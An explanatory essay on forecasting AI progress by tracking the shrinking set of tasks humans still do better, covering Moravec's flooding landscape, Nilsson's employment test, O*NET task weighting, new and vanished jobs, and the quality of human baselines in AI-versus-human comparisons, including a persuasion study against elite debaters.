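# Tracking the Tasks Humans Still Do Better Than AI as a Forecasting Indicator

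## The idea of tracking what humans still do better

One way to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is to list the tasks that people still do better than machines, track how the list shrinks, and extrapolate to the date when few or none remain. This list, called the human-superior set, contains the tasks at which a stated group of humans still outperforms the best available AI. A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, and is smaller than a job. Checking an invoice, for example, is one of many tasks in accountancy. Some versions of the list have five entries, while others have thousands and cover a whole economy.

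*If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, opens with AI researcher Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, was then the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. A day later, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checkers had found every step valid.

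The part of the joke about the hypothesis has come true. Strictly, proving it was never among the tasks humans did better, because no human had proved it either. Research mathematics was among them, but judging how far AI has taken that over requires looking at many problems. The proof also doesn't show whether AI now plans the Boston trip better than a person does. Someone has to test that separately, and the answer may depend on whether the person is a travel agent or a tired parent.

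The same essay explains why its author expected the models of early 2025 to struggle with a similar chore, planning a child's summer. The planner has to consult friends, family and other caregivers over days or weeks, decide what to ask each of them and when to follow up, and keep track of hundreds of constraints, such as camp hours and age limits. The essay's larger complaint is that people were forecasting AI that does everything humans do, but nobody in the field had bothered to describe what humans do.

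### Chess, the flood and the employment test

For decades AI researchers looked for a single task that could stand in for the rest. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual life. The statistician I. J. Good still held in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. *What is AGI?* (2013), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, collects these statements as a caution. By 2013 machines had beaten the best humans at chess for about fifteen years, yet artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, still looked decades away to the institute. Newell's group had considered that there might be a trick to chess, a method as unlike human thought as a wheel is unlike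 a leg, which would play superbly but explain little about the mind, though they saw no sign of one.

A longer list is less vulnerable to one such trick, and the best-known picture of such a list comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argues that a computer is a universal machine whose potential extends evenly over all tasks, while human ability is strong in whatever mattered for survival over a long time and weak in things remote from it. Moravec describes a "landscape of human competence" with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. Improving computers are like water rising over this land. The water began to cover the lowlands around 1950, driving out human calculators and record clerks,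 and had reached the foothills by 1998. Moravec wrote that, at the then-current rate, it would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

Moravec used trends in computing power to estimate how fast the water would rise. He estimated that a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the work of the human retina, based on what robot vision programs needed for similar operations. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain should take about 100 million MIPS. If the trend in prices continued, home computers would have that much before 2030. Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a rate equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of the estimate for a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible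 that Kasparov could apply about that share of his brain's power to chess. Moravec's forecast did not involve counting tasks, since he used the landscape to predict the order in which humans would lose their lead and computing power to predict the dates.

The physicist Max Tegmark changed what height means when he redrew Moravec's landscape for the 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In his caption, which *AI: The Great Flood* (2023) reproduces, elevation is difficulty for computers and sea level is what computers can do. Moravec's version includes a guess that the skills evolution shaped longest should hold out longest. With Tegmark's caption, the low ground floods first by definition, so a forecaster needs an independent measure of difficulty to predict anything from the picture.

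In the 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily hold, and Nilsson would measure progress as "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines" (reprinted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). The article's sample of 22 jobs includes financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal, proofreader, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. The sample came from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate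 all of these jobs, and answered by asking what else "human-level" could mean, since humans do all of them.

Nilsson gave no rate at which the fraction should rise, and a job counts once machines can do it "acceptably", even if people still do it better. A thousand special-purpose programs could also raise the fraction as much as one general system could. Nilsson preferred the general approach. In a passage that Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2005 article argues for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal because, they argued, human intelligence is so varied that a comprehensive and fine-grained measure of progress towards AGI was practically impossible, and a broad goal was the best that researchers could agree on.

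MIRI sketched a way to run the employment test, in which machines would take a vocational exam for each job on a canonical list of economically important jobs. The exam for a lorry driver could be the written and road tests for the US commercial licence. MIRI conceded that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

### O*NET, the standard list

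Most studies since then have started from O*NET instead of writing their own list of tasks. O*NET is the US Department of Labor's database describing occupations by their tasks, activities and abilities. Its predecessor, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, described each job's tasks in terms specific to that job. The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) recounts critics' complaints that it gave no common language for comparing jobs, which O*NET provides. O*NET has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with detailed data, and its August 2026 release contains 18,838 task statements, or about twenty for each of those 923. Each statement links to one or more of some 2,000 "detailed work activities" that recur across occupations, and these are grouped into 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones. People who hold the jobs, and experts on them,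 rate each task for relevance, importance and frequency. O*NET's *Task Statements* classes a task as supplemental rather than core if its relevance is below 67% or its average importance is below 3. O*NET also describes occupations by 52 abilities: 21 cognitive, 12 sensory, 10 psychomotor (controlling and handling objects) and 9 physical.

The trip to Boston falls under O*NET's *Travel Agents*, which lists eight tasks, including talking with the customer to settle destination, dates and budget, computing the cost, booking transport and hotels, and collecting payment. The same profile gives the number of people in the job in 2024 (65,700) and their median pay ($48,450 a year). O*NET appeals to researchers mostly because it is free to download, covers jobs across the economy, and lets them connect a judgment about a task to a number of workers and their total wages. Researchers can also choose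 what to judge AI against. Dorsey, writing for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, separates characteristics of the job, such as tasks, from characteristics of the worker, such as abilities. One researcher might therefore test whether AI can compute the cost of a trip, and another whether it has the deductive reasoning that travel agents need.

### The forecasting argument

Anyone who wants to get from such a list to a forecast needs four premises.

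1. One can list the tasks that people do and draw a fair sample of them. This depends on the notion of a task: where one task stops and the next begins, and how much each should count. O*NET's statements are one answer, Nilsson's whole jobs another.

2. For each task, one can tell whether humans or AI do better. This depends on the notion of being better, which needs a named group of humans and a standard of comparison. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, an essay from the period when GPT-4 was the leading model, shows how far the bar can move. AI might beat the average expert at one well-defined task, or at all the tasks in some jobs, or it might beat humans at every task there is.

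3. The human-superior set shrinks regularly enough to extrapolate. This depends on the notion of a rate of loss, and so on having dates for when tasks left the set and a unit in which to count them. Moravec's half century is a forecast of this kind, with computing power standing in for the count.

4. The shrinkage foretells something that matters. For general AI, this depends on the notion of what remains. The AI researcher François Chollet, for instance, would say general AI has arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for machines. For automated jobs and economic change, it depends on the notion of deployment, the regular use of AI to do work in real organisations. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, takes as a starting point that a technology's economic impact depends on which tasks it can perform.

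*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a small independent project, applies this idea to five tasks. Its author chose poker, image classification, text summarisation, static visual art and human-like dexterity to cover different sides of human cognition, then rated AI against humans on each. Poker programs were consistently superhuman, summarisers were about average and unreliable, and robots were less dexterous than humans except on specific tasks. The author also dated AI's progress where records allowed. In limit hold 'em, a form of poker with capped bets, 18 years passed between the first better-than-average program (1997) and an unbeatable one (2015). In sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, AI took two years, from 2015 to 2017, to go from the average human error rate to half of it. From these comparisons and dates, the author predicted whether AI would replace people in each area or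 assist them.

### Potential, tested performance and use

Forecasts often conflate three meanings of "AI can do this task." The first is potential, or what AI could do in principle with suitable tools and instructions. Exposure indices describe potential, because they estimate how far AI could speed up or perform a task without testing whether it does. The second is tested performance, or what a particular system did on particular trials. The third is use, or the work that people actually hand over to AI.

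Three careful researchers could reach different answers about a travel agent's task of computing the cost of a trip, depending on whether they study potential, test performance, or study use. The first reads the task statement and judges that a language model with access to fares could do it. The second gives the model fifty customer requests and compares its quotes with those of working agents. The third visits agencies to find out who or what prepares the quotes.

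An AI's high test score can be a misleading guide to how well it would do the job. OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. One Useful Thing cites a re-examination that put GPT-4 in the 69th percentile overall and the 48th among people who passed, and adds that passing the exam does not make anyone a good lawyer. In the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that the designers of such exams meant to compare humans with one another, or to judge whether a human is fit for a given task, and warns that the exams can give misleading results for AI.

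People may not use AI for a task it can do, either because it is too expensive or because they prefer a human. In 1998, the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the estimated computing power of a human brain. Moravec argued that year that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of actual people were available, and that human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The essay that opens with the trip to Boston notes that people may want a human therapist, or want to know that a human sang a song, whatever AI can do.

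Nilsson's 2005 article on the employment test first required programs to perform the jobs, but then, as MIRI points out, relaxed this to being able to automate them. One of Nilsson's reasons for the change was that many of the jobs would probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had. Under the relaxed rule, a job counts as soon as machines could do it, even if no worker has been replaced.

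## What counts as a task and how tasks are weighted

The forecasting argument needs a fair list of the tasks people do. Suppose we have one for a self-employed bookkeeper, who has ten tasks, bills each at its own rate, and each week works 40 hours and takes in $2,000. AI is now better at six of the ten, all quick, low-paid tasks such as sorting receipts. These six are 60% of the tasks, but they take 10 hours (25% of the total) and bring in $300 (15% of the pay).

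To get a single number, someone has to choose weights. Give each task i a weight wᵢ, and let Lᵢ be 1 if AI is better at it and 0 if not. The share lost is then

Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The resulting share of tasks lost is 60% if every task has equal weight, 25% if tasks are weighted by hours, and 15% if they are weighted by pay. All three figures are correct, so the share has no definite value until someone chooses the weights.

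The count also depends on how finely the list divides the work. Advising clients is one of the bookkeeper's four remaining tasks. If the list's author splits it into advice on tax, loans, hiring, pensions and software, the list grows to fourteen tasks, AI is still better at six, and the share lost falls from 60% to 43%. If the author instead splits one of the six lost tasks into five, the share rises to 71%. The shares by hours and by pay stay at 25% and 15%, because the hours and pay for the smaller tasks add up to those for the original task.

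Weighting by hours therefore looks safer than counting, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a closer look at the five kinds of advice shows that AI is already better at two of them. The hours spent on those two now count as lost, and the lost share of hours rises above 25%. The share was lower before because all five kinds were rated together as one task.

### Where one task stops and the next begins

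Editing shows how much it matters where one task ends and another begins. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares a national survey of American workers with published classifications of chatbot conversations. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under the O*NET activity "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. People in other occupations edit too, but O*NET includes their editing in activities such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. Someone classifying conversations usually can't see the user's occupation, so a lawyer's request to edit a brief is counted as editing. A researcher asking which tasks AI has taken on would therefore get a different answer from each source, partly because the sources define tasks differently.

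Some researchers divide mixed tasks further before judging them. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model break each O*NET task into steps, estimate the minutes each step takes, and then estimate how many of those minutes a chatbot would save. The model tended to add steps that belonged to the occupation's other tasks, and the researchers had to filter them out. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) told seven models to split each task into two to five subtasks and label the whole task by the part that dominates its time. This rule stops a small, easily automated step from deciding the label, but a task can then count as untouched even if AI would speed up a good part of it.

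Dividing tasks further doesn't lead to a natural smallest unit either. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps. Firms bundle these steps into tasks, and tasks into jobs, by weighing the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordination. In the model, AI can run several neighbouring steps as one chain, so a firm may profit from leaving a step to AI even where a person has the comparative advantage. AI can therefore change the boundaries of the tasks a forecaster is trying to count.

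### Importance, frequency and hours

Most researchers have taken their weights from O*NET's ratings. Some weight tasks by importance, although O*NET doesn't define the term for the workers who rate the tasks. Webb averages the ratings for importance, frequency and relevance. Eloundou and colleagues, whose 2023 ratings of O*NET tasks became the standard exposure estimates, give core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks a weight of one half.

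The choice of ratings for weighting tasks may make little difference. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.9995 between occupations' average scores with and without weighting by task importance. Importance is a poor guide to the time spent on a task, though. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising instruments as highly important, but presumably spend far more of the day cutting hair.

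*Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) weights tasks by how often workers do them, using O*NET's frequency questions. It converts each answer into a number of occurrences a year, from 1 for the rarest tasks to 260 for daily ones and 2,080 for those done hourly or more, and adjusts for workers who never do the task. A task's weight is its share of all occurrences in the occupation. By this measure, work is fairly concentrated. The median occupation has 19 tasks, and on average an occupation's top three account for about 31% of the work.

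Bouquet and Sheffi found that tasks a language model could speed up with the help of additional software make up 42% of American labour input but 51% of the wage bill, because they are concentrated in better-paid jobs. Weighting by pay instead of hours therefore makes AI's reach look larger here, whereas it made the bookkeeper's loss look smaller because the lost tasks paid worse than average. Bouquet and Sheffi had no data on pay for individual tasks, so they split each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to the estimated work.

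Their method assumes that every occurrence of a task takes the same amount of time, so answering one phone call counts as much as completing one analysis. They argue that this distorts the weights only to a limited extent, because frequencies range from 1 to 2,080 while durations are unlikely to differ more than tenfold. But when they assumed that non-routine tasks take five times as long as routine ones, their original weights explained only 56% of the variation in the new ones.

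In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (August 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues tried to supply the missing durations for nearly 18,000 tasks in 876 occupations. The hours a worker spends on a task each day are s = w × f, where w is how long the task takes to do once and f is how many times the worker does it in a day. They took f from O*NET's survey. When they asked a language model for w directly, the answers added up to more hours than people work.

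So the researchers asked an easier question. For every pair of tasks within each occupation, they had GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, judge which takes longer to do once. They discarded ties, "can't tell" answers and any answer to which the model gave a probability below 70%, and ranked the tasks by the remaining comparisons. They then estimated durations with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values that satisfy a set of constraints. The durations had to follow the ranking, with a minimum gap between neighbouring tasks, and the hours for all of an occupation's tasks had to add up to seven a day. Among the solutions that met these constraints, the researchers used the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest task. For 64% of occupations no solution met them all, so the researchers dropped ranking constraints, starting with the shortest tasks,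 until one fitted.

The new weights greatly change the exposure figures for some occupations. The table shows the share of tasks that are highly exposed to AI, calculated with the core and supplemental weights, next to the estimated share of working time those tasks take.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
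| Travel agents | 86% | 82% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Weighting tasks by the time they take lowers exposure for most occupations and raises it for the most exposed. A massage therapist's exposed tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records, take up little of the day. Actuaries have many tasks that involve dealing with people, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies, but are estimated to spend most of their time analysing statistics and calculating premiums. Weighting by time also replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, and 9 of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer service jobs. Travel agents drop out too, although their score hardly changes, because occupations such as actuaries overtake them.

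To check these hours, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had 52 workers in five occupations rank their own tasks by how long each takes to do once. The estimated rankings correlated with the workers' combined rankings at between 0.50 and 0.66 on Kendall's tau, which means that they put roughly 75% to 83% of pairs in the same order. That is about as well as a typical worker agreed with the group. For customer service representatives, the result fell just short of statistical significance. The workers checked only the order, so their rankings don't show whether one task takes twice as long as another or ten times as long. The sizes of the estimates come from the constraints and the researchers' choice of solution.

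Other sets of hours also fit the constraints. For each occupation, the researchers looked for the one that differed most from their own estimates. The average distance across occupations was 1.5 hours, about the same as moving one hour a day from one task to another. The largest was 6 hours, equivalent to moving more than four hours of a seven-hour day. The estimates agree moderately (a rank correlation of 0.55) with an earlier set that Anthropic researchers got by asking a language model for time shares. This is weak support, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their 70% cut-off partly because it raised that correlation.

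The new estimates also conflict with the use of frequency as a stand-in for time. The ranking of tasks by frequency was significantly related to the ranking by hours in only 131 of the 876 occupations, and in those the relation was negative on average, so the tasks people did most often tended to take up less of the day. This doesn't refute Bouquet and Sheffi, because the durations come from a model's comparisons. But two reasonable methods give different answers about which tasks fill a working day, and nobody has timed enough workers to settle which is right.

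Even good estimates of the hours an occupation's workers spend on each task are averages over people who do different things. Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important activities O*NET lists for their occupation and asked which they regularly perform. Workers picked 4.7 on average, so two bookkeepers could lose quite different shares of their work to AI.

### New tasks and vanished ones

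This section has so far treated the list as fixed, but it changes considerably over decades. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimate that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. They compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of some 30,000 job titles, which its staff use to classify what people write on their forms. The index added "Airplane designer" in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Technician, wind turbine" in 2010.

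The 60% is imputed. The index doesn't give the number of people who hold each title, so the economists assumed that workers are spread evenly over the titles in an occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5% of its workers count as doing new work. The same team later tested this assumption in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) by matching the index with job descriptions that respondents wrote in a large Census survey from 2011 to 2023. They found 18.3% of workers in titles introduced since 1970, whereas imputation had implied about one in three.

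The direct count doesn't reach back to 1940, so there is no corrected version of the 60%. Shrinking it in the same proportion would give about a third, but that is probably too low. The imputation overstates employment most for the newest titles, which few people hold yet, and many of the titles in the 60% have had half a century to gain workers. The direct count is also conservative, since it required a closer match for a new title than for an old one. New titles seem to account for a large part of present employment, but it is unproven that they account for most of it.

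New job titles are also an imperfect measure of new tasks, because many mark an old activity that has become a specialism. The Census Bureau adds a title to its index once enough people report it. "Sommelier" entered in 2010, though people served wine before then. O*NET tracks new tasks more directly. Its analysts draft them from workers' comments, research on new technology and information from professional associations, and O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* for August 2026 lists 338 new or revised statements awaiting future surveys. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, object that O*NET updates rarely and from small samples, so they built software to extract tasks from more than 155 million online job advertisements.

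Nobody has comparable figures for work that has disappeared. The Census Bureau seldom removes obsolete job titles from its index, because they may come up again, and Autor and colleagues say this makes the index unsuitable for measuring obsolescence. Individual cases are easy to find, such as that of telephone operators. The American telephone monopoly AT&T introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940, and the number of local operators in each city fell by 50 to 80% within a decade.

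A forecaster with a fixed list misses both the tasks that disappear and the new ones that arise. For example, a list might start with 100 tasks that humans do better than AI today. Over some period, AI overtakes humans at 40 of them, and 10 of those 40 then disappear because no one needs them any more. Meanwhile, 30 new tasks arise, and humans are better at 25 of them. Humans still lead in 60% of the tasks on the original list, but they lead in 85 of the 120 tasks on an updated list, or 71%. Because the original list records losses but not additions, it makes the set of tasks humans do better appear to shrink faster than it does.

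The error can also run the other way if machines do most new tasks from the start. Autor and colleagues think it plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but had no way to measure them. They linked patents to occupations and found that inventions that improve what an occupation produces predict new job titles in it, while inventions that replace its workers' tasks don't. A forecaster therefore can't assume that new human tasks will appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

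### Work that the list leaves out

Task lists leave out some work. A task statement for a travel agent may read "book transport and hotels", which omits noticing that a colleague has promised the same room to someone else, answering to the family if the hotel has closed, and setting other work aside when an airline cancels its flights. People do much of this coordination without being asked, and often without thinking of it as a task.

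Mouchel and colleagues try to restore part of this. They point out that a task that reads as suitable for AI may depend in practice on physical access, real-time interaction or responsibility for serious outcomes. They gave their models six facts about each occupation from O*NET's surveys, including how often people talk face to face and how responsible they are for others' health and safety. The models also received news and research passages and the instructions for splitting tasks. This context mainly changed the overall level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. It described the occupation but did not record what its workers do in an unplanned hour.

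Work that O*NET doesn't list also takes time, and nobody knows how much. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assumed that breaks, commuting and unlisted tasks take up one hour of an eight-hour day in every occupation. The actual amount probably differs a good deal between, for example, a hospital ward and a data-entry office.

### When a fixed list can still show a trend

Even an imperfect sample of tasks can show the direction of change over a few years, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone is losing weight. If researchers keep the same tasks, weights and standard of judgment, and AI is judged better at more of the tasks each year, the trend is real. O*NET's task list changes slowly enough for this kind of comparison. Its August 2026 release had 42 more tasks than the previous one, which had 18,796.

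Comparing ratings over time requires constant instructions as well as a constant task list. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index so that anyone can compare two editions task by task, but their 2026 instructions describe a more capable AI system than those for the 2023 ratings did. This makes sense for measuring current exposure, but it means that a difference between the 2023 and 2026 ratings reflects both progress in AI and the change in instructions.

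Hours must also stay fixed at their values in some starting year. Suppose the bookkeeper hands all six lost tasks to AI and fills the week with the other four. A new survey would show zero hours for the six tasks, and using those hours as weights would drop the share lost from 25% to zero just as AI took over the work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that others can cheaply re-estimate their weights as jobs change, which is useful for describing work but would spoil a series meant to track losses.

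The measured speed of change also depends on how the list divides up the work, even if the list stays constant. Suppose AI now overtakes the bookkeeper at every kind of client advice. On the original list of ten tasks, the share lost rises from 60% to 70%. On the list of fourteen, where advice counts five times, it rises from 43% to 79%. Both lists show the right direction, but one rise is 10 percentage points and the other is 36, so extrapolating from them gives very different dates.

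The end date is even harder to estimate because it depends on work outside the sample. If unlisted work takes one hour in eight, AI could be better at every listed task while people were still better at up to an eighth of the day's work. The trend in listed tasks applies to unlisted work only if AI overtakes people at both at a similar pace. That is doubtful for coordination and responsibility, which are hard to write down. This is partly why they are missing from lists, and it also makes them hard to test.

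The task list has to change over a forecast as long as Moravec's half century. Statisticians who track consumer prices have the same problem, because people stop buying some goods and start buying others. They periodically replace the basket of goods, and price both the old and new baskets for one period so that they can join the two series. Forecasters could similarly judge the same AI systems against both the old and new task lists in the year of the switch, to separate the effect of changes in AI from the effect of changing the list.

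## What it means for humans to be better at a task

In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in a ten-hour contest at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. The model came second, ahead of the other human finalists, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*. Whether humans were still better at this kind of programming depends on whether the AI is compared with the best person in the contest or with the other finalists, who were also among the world's leading programmers.

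The forecasting argument's second premise is that one can tell, for each task, whether humans or AI do better. This requires choosing which people to compare with AI, how much time and money and which tools each side gets, and how to combine many results into one verdict. Changing any of these choices can move a task on or off the list of tasks humans do better.

One of a travel agent's tasks is computing the cost of a trip. Suppose an AI system prices 92 of 100 requests correctly, at 50 cents per request. A typical agent prices 88 correctly and needs 20 minutes per request, which costs about $7.80 at the median wage. The other figures in the table are also invented.

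| Comparison | People | AI | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical agent, share of quotes correct | 88% | 92% | AI |
| Agency's best agent, share correct | 97% | 92% | People |
| Best agent with only two minutes per quote | 75% | 92% | AI |
| Typical agent, correct quotes for $100 | 11 | 184 | AI |
| Typical agent, costliest mistake in 100 quotes | $30 | $3,000 | People |
| Typical agent, requests priced correctly ten times out of ten | 84 | 78 | People |
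| Typical agent who checks the AI's quotes, share correct | 95% | 92% | People with AI |

Even when humans and AI do the same work under the same conditions, one can have higher average quality while the other is more reliable. Humans are better on average if the mean quality of their work is higher, and more reliable if their work is more likely to meet the lowest quality a customer will accept. For example, a person might score 70 every time, while an AI scores 90 nine times out of ten and 0 the tenth time. The AI has the higher mean, 81, but if customers accept nothing below 60, the person's work is always acceptable and the AI's is unacceptable one time in ten.

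### The best human, the team and the bill

When an AI is described as better than the best human at a task, this usually means it beat the best human who entered a particular competition. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, against 498.27 for the top contestant. The system had the same time limit, internet access and number of submissions as the humans, so the comparison was unusually well matched, but the contestants were secondary-school students. That year's AtCoder finals gave a stronger result because the opponents were among the best programmers of any age. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, published by The Decoder, reports that an OpenAI system solved all five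 problems in the algorithm division and beat every finalist.

Sometimes AI is compared with a group of people rather than an individual. A superforecaster is someone with an exceptional record of predicting events, but *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent studies define "superforecaster level" as the combined forecast of a group of experts. Combining forecasts usually cancels some individual errors, so an AI could beat most individual superforecasters and still fall short of "superforecaster level".

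How humans compare with AI also depends on how a contest combines results. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), a test built from AtCoder's open-ended problems, OpenAI's o4-mini-high model ranked in the top 11.8% of humans by contest rating but only the top 22.3% by average performance. AI models typically did better in short contests than in long ones, where people had time to devise more sophisticated solutions.

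Few comparisons of humans and AI include the cost. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, did report one, though: its agent used $1,300 of computing to finish first among more than 800 entrants in an AtCoder programming contest. Whether a person would have been cheaper depends on what an hour of a top programmer's time costs.

### How good the human baselines are

A claim that AI has overtaken people is only as reliable as its human baseline, the measured human performance that the AI's score is compared with. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 52 had no human baseline. Of the 49 with a baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people taking the test, so readers of the others can't tell whether people had ten seconds per image or ten minutes.

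A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues examined human baselines across AI evaluation. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists faults the review documented: small samples, samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different sets of questions for humans and models, and no statement of uncertainty. Without a statement of uncertainty, a comparison can look conclusive when it isn't. If five people average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the human mean runs from about 51% to 89%, so an AI score of 80% doesn't show that the AI is better than people like them.

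Human baselines can also be too high. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI with humans on several benchmarks. For two of them, simulated office work and household chores done by robots, it sets the human score at 100% because the designers chose tasks that people routinely do. But office workers make mistakes, so a forecaster who holds AI to a perfect score will still list a task as one humans do better after AI has surpassed the people who do it.

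*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. It also asks developers without a human baseline to explain why. For work that has no right answer, the choice of judge also matters. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals grade work without knowing who did it, and the automated grader agreed with them somewhat less often than they agreed with one another.

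Researchers disagree about whom to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The first design suits questions about general ability, and the second suits questions about replacing specialists. AI can beat typical adults at a task years before it beats specialists. Developers tested poker programs almost exclusively against professionals, which makes it hard to say when the programs passed an average player, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out.

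Romero and colleagues want to replace the single human score with a scale based on everyone alive. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is

L = −log_B(p)

With B set to 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred can answer a question at level 2. "Human level" then means a position among all people. Finding p is difficult because nobody has tested a sample of the whole world. The researchers start with results from school assessments and reasoning tests, tell a language model who took the tests, and ask it to estimate how the world's population would do. They could check this method by predicting a full sample's results from those of its subgroups, but they could not check the final extrapolation from the sample to the world.

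### AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) met most of these standards. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a typed conversation with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

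The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals by vote, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows, in points on the 100-point scale, how much each group shifted opinion relative to the control group and how much further the AI shifted it.

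| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. People have improved at board games by studying stronger programs, so humans might have regained the lead this way. The debaters used 54% more checkable claims afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead of 4.1 comes from the coaching experiment alone. Its lead over debaters before coaching, calculated in the same way, was 6.0. No individual persuader in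 the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The AI did lose its lead when the researchers held it to human length and speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness well, whether or not the claims were accurate.

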